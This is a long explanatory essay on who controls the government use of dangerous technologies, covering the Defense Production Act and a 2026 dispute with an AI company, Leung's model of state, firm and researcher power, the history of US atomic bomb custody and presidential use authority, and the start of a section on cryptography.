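# Who controls the government use of dangerous technologies, and how state demand for control grows

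## Who can control a technology once it exists

Control over a technology is the power to decide who may have it and what they may do with it. When a technology is dangerous, or useful in war, intelligence or policing, its inventors, the firms that sell it, the bodies that license it and the state tend to claim that power at once. In 2015 and 2016, for example, the FBI tried to compel Apple to write custom software to unlock iPhones that the FBI held but could not read. No statute had been written for this purpose, and no law clearly obliged Apple to help, so the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that lets courts fill gaps in their powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because, in the judge's view, Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority, as the law professor Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't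 Do to Anthropic* (2026).

### Possession, permission and what a state may want

Deployment means putting a technology into use, as distinct from inventing or building it. Many of the technologies in dispute are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses, so both firms and armed forces want them.

Custody is physical possession of a weapon or system, and use authority is the recognised right to order its use. Different people often hold the two. For example, a crew that guards a missile has custody of it but may have no right to fire it. The split can be more awkward with software, because a supplier that runs a program on its own servers keeps custody while a ministry uses it, and the supplier can in principle switch it off.

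A government that asks for "control" may want different things. Demand for access is a state's wish to use a technology itself, on its own terms. Demand for denial is its wish to keep a technology or knowledge from rivals, criminals or the public. A state may also want to settle use authority, meaning who gives the order to use the technology. These wishes can conflict. A firm barred from selling abroad earns less, so it has less to spend on what its home country's army wants next. A government can also buy and install a system, then find that the contract forbids the use it intended.

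### What a state can do

Money is the mildest way for a state to control a technology. The state can attach conditions to research grants, direct the work of laboratories it owns, or buy shares in private firms. In July 2025 MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earth elements, announced that the US Department of Defense would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. That put the department on course to become the company's largest shareholder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

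Governments use secrecy law and export controls to deny a technology to others. Secrecy law makes it an offence to disclose certain information, and it can bind even the person who discovered it. Export controls require government permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. A firm can still build and sell at home, but it needs a licence to sell abroad, and the licence can set conditions on the buyer and the use. These controls also cost the exporting country business. Leung (2019) notes in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on the politics of strategic technologies, that the Pentagon for years wanted the strongest possible barriers against American technology leaking to the East, and accepted commercial harm to allies and American exporters.

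A government is also a customer and can set terms in the purchase contract. An "all lawful purposes" clause lets it use a product for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's own limits. The supplier can refuse to sign, but it then loses the sale and may lose much more if the government excludes it as a supplier. The US government can do this through a supply chain risk designation, a legal label that lets it keep a supplier out of its systems on security grounds.

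Officials can also make requests that have no legal force, such as asking a firm to delay a product or a scientist to hold back a paper. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, observes that the possibility that officials might use a power sometimes gives them enough leverage to get a result through consultation. Informal requests leave little record, so this kind of control is the hardest to study.

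### How the Defense Production Act works

The main American statute for compelling firms is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, with seven powers. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog: the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. A president can therefore no longer take a firm's property under the Act, but Titles I, III and VII remain.

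Title I contains the compulsory powers, and its core is a single paragraph, the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president may require a firm to put any contract he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence ahead of its other contracts. To secure that priority, he may require any firm he finds capable of the work to accept the order. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he judges necessary. The Commerce Department runs the priorities system on his behalf, under a delegation that the Federal Acquisition Regulation describes.

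Some of these powers are much better established than others. Priority gives the government the same product as everyone else, only sooner. Rozenshtein calls this power well established and says agencies use it regularly, for software as well as hardware. Forced acceptance and allocation go much further and have had little testing. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and two administrations redirected medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Baker finds that presidents have otherwise barely used allocation since the 1950s.

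The priority power has several limits. It does not cover employment contracts, so a president cannot use it to make an engineer take a job or stay in one. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship in that market. The regulations also let a firm reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A firm that ignores a valid order risks criminal penalties.

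The main dispute is whether the state may demand a product that the firm does not make. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have held that it may. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant so large a power, and Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has lately been sceptical of agencies that draw vast authority from ambiguous text. The issue seldom arises for a tank factory, but it matters for a service that comes with limits on its use, because the service without those limits could be seen as either the same product on different terms or a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power favours the government where the limits are only contractual, and that the government would have a weaker case for demanding changes to the product itself. The question arose in practice in February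 2026, when officials threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported.

The other two titles rely mostly on incentives and information. Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand supply. The Pentagon invested in MP Materials under this title, although it does not explicitly authorise buying shares. Title VII lets the president demand information from firms, and the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. It also lets firms make voluntary agreements with the government. President Trump invoked that provision for munitions during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

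The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defence" covers energy production, critical infrastructure, homeland security and space as well as arms. In October 2026 Trump found that oil production and refining were essential to national defence, which could open federal funding to fossil fuel projects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that a tool for wartime mobilisation has become a general instrument of presidential economic intervention. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats the same breadth as the purpose of the law and expects that its application to AI could be substantial. Both may be right about the scope. But the recent uses of the Act are poor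 precedents for what a supplier may forbid its customers to do, because subsidising a refinery gives the state more oil without settling that question.

The Act is also temporary. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). It extends the Act only to 11 December, according to the section-by-section summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would renew the Act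 for five years and limit the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit may restrict the president less than it appears to, because the president declares national emergencies.

### What firms and researchers can do

A firm can refuse to sell a technology to the state, but this works only while no law compels the sale and no competitor has a substitute. Leung expected some AI firms to decline military work on ethical grounds and others to accept it with little resistance. Where both kinds of firm exist, the state may still get the capability after one firm refuses, though some months later and without the best version of the product.

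The firm can also sell the technology with limits on its use. A usage policy is a supplier's contractual list of what customers may not do with its product. These policies are hard to enforce because the supplier has to learn of a breach, which is difficult when the customer is an intelligence agency, and then be willing to cut off a large buyer. Technical restrictions rely less on the customer's good faith. The maker can disable a function, block the product in certain places or train an AI model to refuse certain requests. The parties can quickly remove a clause by signing a new contract, but removing a trained refusal takes engineering work.

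Researchers can publish their methods, resign, or raise public alarm. Once foreigners have read a published method, a state can no longer keep it from them, but the researchers also lose any say they had over its use. Resigning deprives an employer of a skill, and its effect depends on how scarce the skill is and how many people leave together. Public alarm drives away firms' customers and staff. None of these actions gives researchers authority over how the technology is used, and inventing a technology has never by itself conferred that authority.

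### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

Leung's thesis proposes a model of how the balance among these parties shifts over time. The model covers strategic general purpose technologies, Leung's term for those that could deliver vast economic value, substantially affect national security and be used across many fields. Leung scored seven candidates on those properties and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, all in the United States, as case studies. Leung excluded nuclear technology because it scored low on generality, despite scoring high on economic value and security, so the model was not built to cover the atomic bomb.

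The model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom Leung defines as people in academic and not-for-profit institutions, want to pursue research, preferably in the open. This definition fits the early decades of most technologies better than it fits AI, where many leading researchers work for firms, as Leung acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis. The actors' goals stay fixed, but each actor's position on four matters changes. Capacity to innovate is a resource for all three actors, while each of the other matters is a resource for some and a constraint on others. Leung expects the following changes as a technology matures.

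| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Constraint, steady |
| Capacity to innovate | Resource, shrinking | Resource, growing | Resource, shrinking |
| Laws and regulation | Resource, growing | Constraint, tightening | Constraint, tightening |
| Public concern | Constraint, tightening | Constraint, tightening | Resource, steady |

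In the first phase, *emergence and promise*, a series of discoveries opens a field whose uses are still unclear. Private investors find it too uncertain, so the government funds the work at universities and state laboratories.

The *commercialisation and proliferation* phase begins when the first private firms appear, patents multiply and private capital arrives. Markets and supply chains spread across borders, other countries build up their own capabilities, and the leading country loses ground relative to them. The technology's military value also becomes clearer. According to Leung, armed forces often step up their efforts to adopt a technology after someone has used it successfully in combat. That success removes much of the doubt about whether the technology works, and rivals can see it too. Fear of malicious use grows during this phase.

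In the last phase, *consolidation and contestation*, a few firms dominate the market and their friction with the state increases. This phase typically starts with a sudden event, such as a highly visible failure or misuse that frightens the public and gives regulators an opportunity to act. Leung dates the three phases for cryptography from 1970, 1981 and 1991. For AI, the second phase began in 2013 and was still under way when Leung wrote.

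The model predicts that the state will both depend on firms more and restrict them more. The dependence follows from the table's second row. Innovation moves into companies, the state's own laboratories fall behind, and foreign competition makes the gap harder to tolerate, so the state has to buy from companies. The restriction follows from the third row and the state's fear of proliferation. A mature industry has identifiable products and companies that a law can target, which scattered early research does not, and those companies want to sell worldwide while the state wants to keep the technology from adversaries. Firms also face pressure when the public or their own staff object to military customers. Researchers are worse off than firms because their funding tie to the state weakens while the state becomes more inclined to restrict what they publish and where they take their knowledge.

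Leung used this to forecast that AI firms would face more legislation, more export controls and more pressure to serve national defence, and that researchers' influence would shrink. Events since 2019 have tested these forecasts. The historical cases are a weaker test of the model than they look, because Leung drew it from existing literature and "general intuition" and then refined it partly using the same cases that corroborate it.

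Two features of the model matter for any wider use of it. First, the state's goals in the model correspond fairly well to access (military leadership) and denial (protection from risk), but none corresponds to use authority. The model therefore implies that a state has no remaining dispute with its suppliers once it has the technology and has kept it from its rivals. Second, the model's driving variable is maturity. As a technology matures, its military value rises, but so do the number of firms, the number of foreign buyers and public alarm, and any of these could tighten state control on its own.

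### A claim that evidence could contradict

The common claim that governments want more control as a technology's military value rises is hard to refute, because nearly any official act can be interpreted as wanting control. A testable version is that, within one country and for one technology, the government makes more or stronger demands after the military value has visibly risen than it made before. These could be demands for access to the technology, for denying it to others, or for authority over its use. It would count against the claim if a government saw the value rise and then relaxed its rules or kept letting its suppliers decide. It would also count against the claim if the demands came before the rise, or if they followed a scandal or a commercial boom while military value stayed the same.

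Military value must be measured independently of the controls themselves, or the argument is circular. Leung defines it as the potential to transform what a military force can do, either by adding a new capability or by strengthening an existing one. Signs of it include use in combat, military spending on the technology, adoption by rival forces and performance in trials. Leung distinguishes military value from security risk, which is the harm the technology could cause through criminals, hostile states or accidents, and notes that either is enough to get the state involved. A cipher used by a drug gang, for example, may lead to strict controls without making an army any stronger.

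State demand for control can be seen in statutes, licence conditions, contract terms, orders, lawsuits, threats and requests. Failed demands should be counted too, because a state that failed to get control wanted it as much as one that succeeded. Access, denial and use authority need separate tallies, since a government might loosen export rules to keep its suppliers prosperous while insisting on freer use of their products, and a single score would show no change. It also helps to rank demands roughly by strength, from requests to contract terms to legal orders or the exclusion of a supplier. The evidence will still be uneven because classified orders and private telephone calls become public late or never, so a technology can look free of state demands when they are only undisclosed.

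## The atomic bomb: scientists, the president and the armed forces, 1939 to 1961

Physicists were the first to try to control the atomic bomb, and they did so by keeping quiet about it. The bomb depends on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus and releases energy. If each split frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone identified fission, and kept the idea secret because he saw its military use (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

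### From voluntary secrecy to an army project

In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn, working in Germany, discovered uranium fission and published the finding almost at once. Szilard guessed that Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie would see what it implied, and he planned to ask them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard then argued with Fermi for months about keeping results private. Joliot-Curie's team in France heard the same appeal but decided to publish. Their second article, published in *Nature* on 22 April 1939, reported how many neutrons fission releases and showed that there were enough for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* ran an article about possible large fission explosions, and on the same day German officials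 held a secret meeting that led directly to a project in their war office.

Szilard's scheme needed the consent of everyone who knew, and he had nothing to offer them or threaten them with, so it would probably have failed even without his cold. Ord judges that the chain reaction was very easy to discover once physicists knew about fission, so silence in Paris might have delayed the discovery by months but hardly by years.

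Szilard had failed to keep the knowledge from Germany, and he now wanted the United States to get the weapon first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, who supported the work. The work then stalled for about three years under a badly run and poorly funded committee. When British scientists sent a report with much better theory, the head of the American programme, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report contained, and the two of them lobbied Washington. Funding then rose, from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the last three.

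The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Engineer District and put General Leslie Groves in charge. At its peak the project employed about one in every thousand Americans. So the state's demand for access grew with the bomb's military value, but in 1942 that value was still an estimate by scientists, who had spent years pressing it on officials who showed little interest.

The scientists gave up control over the bomb in exchange for state support. On 13 July 1945, near Alamogordo in New Mexico, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test device. This formally transferred the plutonium from the Los Alamos scientists to the army, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). By then, several groups of scientists had tried to influence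 how the army would use the bomb.

### The Franck Report, the Scientific Panel and the Szilard petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the project's laboratory in Chicago, where a group led by James Franck and including Szilard began to write a reply, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

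The group finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June. The report argued that the American monopoly could not last, because other countries' physicists knew the basic science and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium in its territory. It also argued that a larger American stockpile would not make the country safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities. The group concluded that safety required an international agreement, and that the United States would lose the trust needed for one if it made a surprise attack on Japan. The group proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United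 Nations and the American public approved.

A second argument in the report gets less attention. If no agreement was possible, the first explosion would start an arms race, so the United States should put off even a demonstration to lengthen its lead. The group expected a substantial stockpile to take five or six years to build. A reader who thought diplomacy hopeless therefore had a reason to hold the bomb back, apart from any humanitarian one.

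Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a cover note objecting that the group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that if the bomb was not used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Historians do not know whether Stimson read the report. Army censors later inked out parts of every copy. They removed one full sentence, and where the group had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, they wrote "thousand".

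The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel (Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi) gave the official scientific answer on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that its members' scientific colleagues disagreed, but it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used. It also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

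Szilard then circulated a petition arguing that the United States could not justify atomic attacks on Japan, at least until it had published its peace terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. The museum's account gives 69 signatures at the Chicago laboratory and 67 at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

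One explanation for these failures is that officials shut the scientists out. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered a "soundproof wall" between the laboratory and Washington. The lie about Stimson's whereabouts, the censorship and the undelivered petition all support his account. Franck's group also finished too late, ten days after the Interim Committee had reached its conclusion.

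The other view is that the government was right to decide and the scientists had no standing to overrule it. Knowing how a bomb works does not qualify a physicist to predict whether Japan will surrender or how the Soviet Union will react, and physicists do not answer to voters as a president does. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, so officials could not have deferred to them as a group. In principle this view seems correct, and Franck and colleagues largely accepted it. They disclaimed any authority on national policy and asked that "the highest political leadership" make the decision instead of military tacticians. In asking this, they assumed that a political leader was going to decide.

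### Truman's order of 10 August 1945

Harry Truman became president in April 1945 and inherited the bomb project. Groves wrote the order for the atomic attacks, and Stimson approved it on 25 July. Truman had assented informally and signed nothing, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page on the history website The President and the Bomb. Groves later described the president's decision as one of "noninterference". Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States also needed British consent to use the bomb on a third party. Stimson was a civilian who answered to the president, so the armed forces had not acted entirely on their own, but Truman, the elected official on whom the democratic argument relies, contributed very little to the decision.

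Truman may also have misunderstood what he was letting happen. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman more likely than not believed Hiroshima was a military base. Truman had backed Stimson's campaign to take Kyoto off the target list, and he apparently took this for a choice between a city and a base. On Wellerstein's account, he learned the truth on 8 August, two days after the attack, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki the next day. This account reconstructs Truman's beliefs from a thin record, but it does explain why he publicly called Hiroshima a military base. Historians have often read that statement as a deliberate deception, as Ross notes in a review of Wellerstein's book, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026).

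On 10 August Groves told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that another bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. Marshall replied that the army was not to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That day Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. The commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

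Until 10 August the bombing would go ahead unless the president stopped it, but from then on it needed his order. Truman demanded this use authority four days after the bomb had plainly shown its military value. But as far as anyone can tell, he acted out of horror at the killing and fear that he had lost control of the weapon. A military planner impressed by the same explosion would have wanted easier access to the bomb, and the armed forces soon asked for it.

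### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the Baruch Plan

Congress now had to decide who would own the project in peacetime. The army backed the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and run the agency day to day. Scientists from the project campaigned against it. Congress and eventually Truman turned to a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became law on 1 August 1946 with Truman's signature. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time civilian commissioners. The commission took over all the army's atomic weapons and materials at the start of 1947. The armed forces had no seat on the commission but could communicate with it through a Military Liaison Committee.

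The Act allowed the president to direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". Officials have often cited this clause as the legal basis for the president's sole power to order a nuclear attack. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the clause concerns custody and that the Act does not mention who may order use. The distinction between custody and use hardly mattered while civilians held the bombs, because the armed forces had to receive them before they could use them.

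The scientists won civilian control but lost on openness. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and on the production of their explosive material. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, until the government releases it. This goes further than the secrecy orders later placed on cryptographic inventions, which officials had to issue case by case. Late changes to the bill added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. Seven years after Szilard asked a handful of colleagues to keep quiet voluntarily in 1939, the law required everyone in the country to do so. It also stopped most exchange with Britain, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb.

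Meanwhile the United States sought the kind of agreement that Franck's group had wanted. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto, and the plan failed within months. According to Ross's summary of Wellerstein, appointing Baruch was one of Truman's missteps. After international control failed, branches of the American government argued with each other over the bomb.

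### The custody dispute under Truman

The stockpile at the centre of the dispute was tiny. On 3 April 1947 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman on it. The written report left the number of weapons blank, and Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about 13, none of them assembled.

The armed forces argued that they should have custody because the people who would use a weapon should know its defects, train with it and keep it close at hand, and because divided command could cause confusion in an emergency. The commission replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that its scientists needed access to improve them. Lilienthal's deeper objection was that the bomb was a unique instrument with enormous political consequences. He suspected that the military were using a technical question to get answers to larger ones,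 such as whether the president would use the bomb at all and against what.

The Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948 made the matter urgent. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the bombs stayed in the United States. On 15 July he told Defense Secretary James Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Defense Department. On 21 July both sides argued their case to him. Truman told the officers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he refused the transfer.

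Truman had mixed motives for refusing to give the military custody of atomic bombs. The official reasons included public policy, the link between custody and research, and the world situation. Forrestal recorded that Truman told him privately that the coming election had decided the matter and that they could reconsider it afterwards. Rivalry between the services also weakened the military's case. The budget director, James Webb, had watched Truman reprimand the service chiefs in May, and told Lilienthal that handing atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Truman refused again after winning the election, so electoral politics cannot be the whole explanation.

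Nobody had yet written down who could order an atomic attack. In May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a ruling and mentioned the possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might use the bomb on their own initiative. The State Department said the question had never officially come before it. The National Security Council replied to Royall in September 1948 with a paper, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30. NSC-30 directed the armed forces to plan for using atomic weapons and left the decision to use them to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required". It did not describe the circumstances in which he would approve their use.

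NSC-30 appears to be the first formal statement of the president's sole authority, three years after Hiroshima. It was a policy paper, which a later president could have replaced. When Truman's remarks about Korea caused alarm in November 1950, the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use, although no such law existed.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and many in Congress demanded more weapons. Some physicists and officials wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October the commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against this. Most members thought the United States should never build the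 weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Ross mentions considerable anti-communist pressure at home as part of the background.

Unlike in 1945, the scientists had an official committee, a clear and united recommendation, and months to make their case, and nobody lied to them about a minister's whereabouts. They still lost, which suggests that a better hearing for Franck or Szilard would not have changed the outcome in 1945 either. Advisers could influence a president who was undecided or who shared their fears, as Truman did about custody, but not one who thought that a rival would build the weapon first.

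### How the armed forces gained custody

Civilian custody was already weaker in practice than on paper. In about 1950, the commission had eleven employees at Baker, a permanent storage site where roughly 500 military personnel inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had argued in 1948 that the military could not become competent to judge and improve the bombs, but by 1950 nobody doubted that the military could look after them.

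The two sides could then divide custody of the bombs, because the fissile core of an early bomb was a separate capsule that a crew inserted before use. Soldiers could hold the heavy casing, with its explosives and electronics, while civilians kept the capsule. In June 1950 the commission gave the military 90 casings for training. After the Korean War broke out, Truman let the armed forces store more casings abroad, and by the end of July there were 89 in Britain. None could produce a nuclear explosion until aircraft brought the capsules from the United States.

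On 6 April 1951 Truman released complete bombs for the first time, assigning nine personally to the air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg. The air force moved them to Guam that summer. Five days after the release, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. According to Ross, Wellerstein sees the transfer as a signal of support for the military just as Truman was removing its most famous officer. This bargain was unspoken, so the evidence for it is bound to be circumstantial. Oddly, the Joint Chiefs rejected a proposal that April to give them enough capsules for all the casings they held, calling it "untimely" without explaining why.

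Truman never released more than those nine. The table shows how many weapons were in each side's custody at the end of selected fiscal years, based on figures from Wainstein and colleagues, with percentages calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year | Civilian custody | Military custody | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
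| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The change to military custody came under Dwight Eisenhower, though Truman had prepared it. In September 1952 Truman approved rules that gave the Defense Department custody of all weapons abroad and as many at home as readiness required. On 20 June 1953 Eisenhower authorised the military to hold a capsule for every casing stored on ships and in territory where the United States needed no other country's permission. Storage in Britain, Morocco and West Germany followed in 1954, and that December he approved storing weapons at air bases across the United States.

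The main argument for these transfers was that an attack might come with too little warning to hand over the weapons in time. Forrestal had complained of delay in 1948, when no other country could mount an atomic attack. By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own bombs and aircraft to carry them. That March the commission estimated that a presidential order to hand over the weapons would reach the storage sites in twelve minutes. Roger Kyes, the deputy defense secretary, answered that the estimate assumed ideal conditions and ignored the difficulty of reaching many people in scattered places during an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 proved him right, because both authorisation and notification were seriously delayed. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure that would automatically transfer the commission's remaining finished weapons to the military once a senior commander declared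 a defence emergency.

From August 1955 the commission still insisted on keeping custody of the largest weapons, those with a yield above 600 kilotons (about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb), even when they were on military bases. It had to post civilian custodians there, and nobody could insert a capsule without a custodian's consent. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson objected that a bomber that fled a threatened base with an incomplete weapon would have to land again before it could attack. From 1957 the commission let designated military officers act as its custodians everywhere, and by then its custody was largely nominal. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959.

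Meanwhile, new designs had removed the technical basis for sharing custody. In a sealed-pit weapon, the fissile core is permanently built into the bomb or warhead, so civilians cannot store it separately in a capsule, and whoever holds the weapon holds all of it. The new design suited air defence missiles, which had to be ready within minutes. It made the shift to military custody hard to reverse, but it cannot have started that shift, because the military already held a third of the stockpile in 1955, when most weapons still used capsules.

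The presidential directives for fiscal 1960 and 1961 left less than 10 percent of the stockpile in civilian custody, according to a paper with no named author that a White House aide circulated in May 1961 with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. Any concerted civilian resistance had ended by the spring of 1956, according to the paper. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls control assertive when it puts civilian checks first and delegative when it puts readiness first. A chapter title in his *Guarding the guardians* dates the shift from assertive to delegative control to 1953–1958.

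### Why use authority stayed with the president

Custody had given Truman practical control over the bomb, but losing it did not weaken the president's authority on paper. Under the rules of September 1952, the military could hold the weapons, while the president would authorise the defense secretary to use them, under whatever conditions the president chose. The President and the Bomb traces this presidential authority to Truman's fear of what the military might do and finds that constitutional arguments for it came only afterwards. Later presidents had no reason to give it up.

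The armed forces did not ask for it either. They complained about uncertainty, because they were building a strategy around a weapon that the president might refuse to release. In October 1953 Eisenhower largely addressed this complaint by approving NSC 162/2, a policy that let the Joint Chiefs plan on using nuclear weapons whenever it made military sense. In 1951 the National Security Council's staff had proposed a procedure for consulting the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission before a decision to use the bomb. The chiefs rejected it as a restriction on the president's authority and on their own. They were better off with a single decision-maker whom they could advise directly than with a committee.

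Britain also lost its say over American use of the bomb. A new arrangement in 1948 cancelled the Quebec Agreement, and in December 1950 Truman promised only to keep Prime Minister Clement Attlee informed. Britain kept a veto over attacks launched from bases on its own territory because it controlled that territory.

In 1956 Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, a practice known as predelegation. An officer who fired under that authority would be carrying out a presidential order, but one that the president had given before anybody knew the circumstances. Predelegation kept the legal principle of sole presidential authority but gave up some of the control that Truman had wanted from it.

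Supplying American weapons to allied forces made it even harder to say who had custody. The Defense Department held that the United States kept custody of a weapon as long as anyone else would have to use force to take it. By early 1960 the plans for NATO, the Western military alliance, included allied fighters on alert with American warheads attached and an American guard beside them. Chet Holifield, the acting chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee, was willing to count the guard as custody while the aircraft was on the ground. But he told a hearing that February that he had no doubt possession passed to the ally once the aircraft took off, and that he did not think the president had the constitutional power to allow this before an attack. Senator Clinton Anderson thought custody ended earlier, when the crew attached the weapon. The State and Defense Departments maintained that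 the United States had custody throughout.

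## Cryptography: researchers and the US National Security Agency, 1975 to 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and reads foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's own, and these two jobs often conflict. In 1946 Congress had made ideas about atomic weapons "born secret", but it never did the same for ideas about codes. When university researchers took up cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA therefore had to restrain them with laws that Congress had written for arms exporters and patent applicants, and later with requests.

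### How encryption works and why the NSA wanted to limit it

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and the cipher is the procedure that uses it. In a traditional cipher, the sender and the recipient share one key, which they have to exchange secretly beforehand. An embassy can send keys by courier, but this isn't feasible for millions of strangers.

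In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people send encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Each user has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT designed a practical version called RSA.

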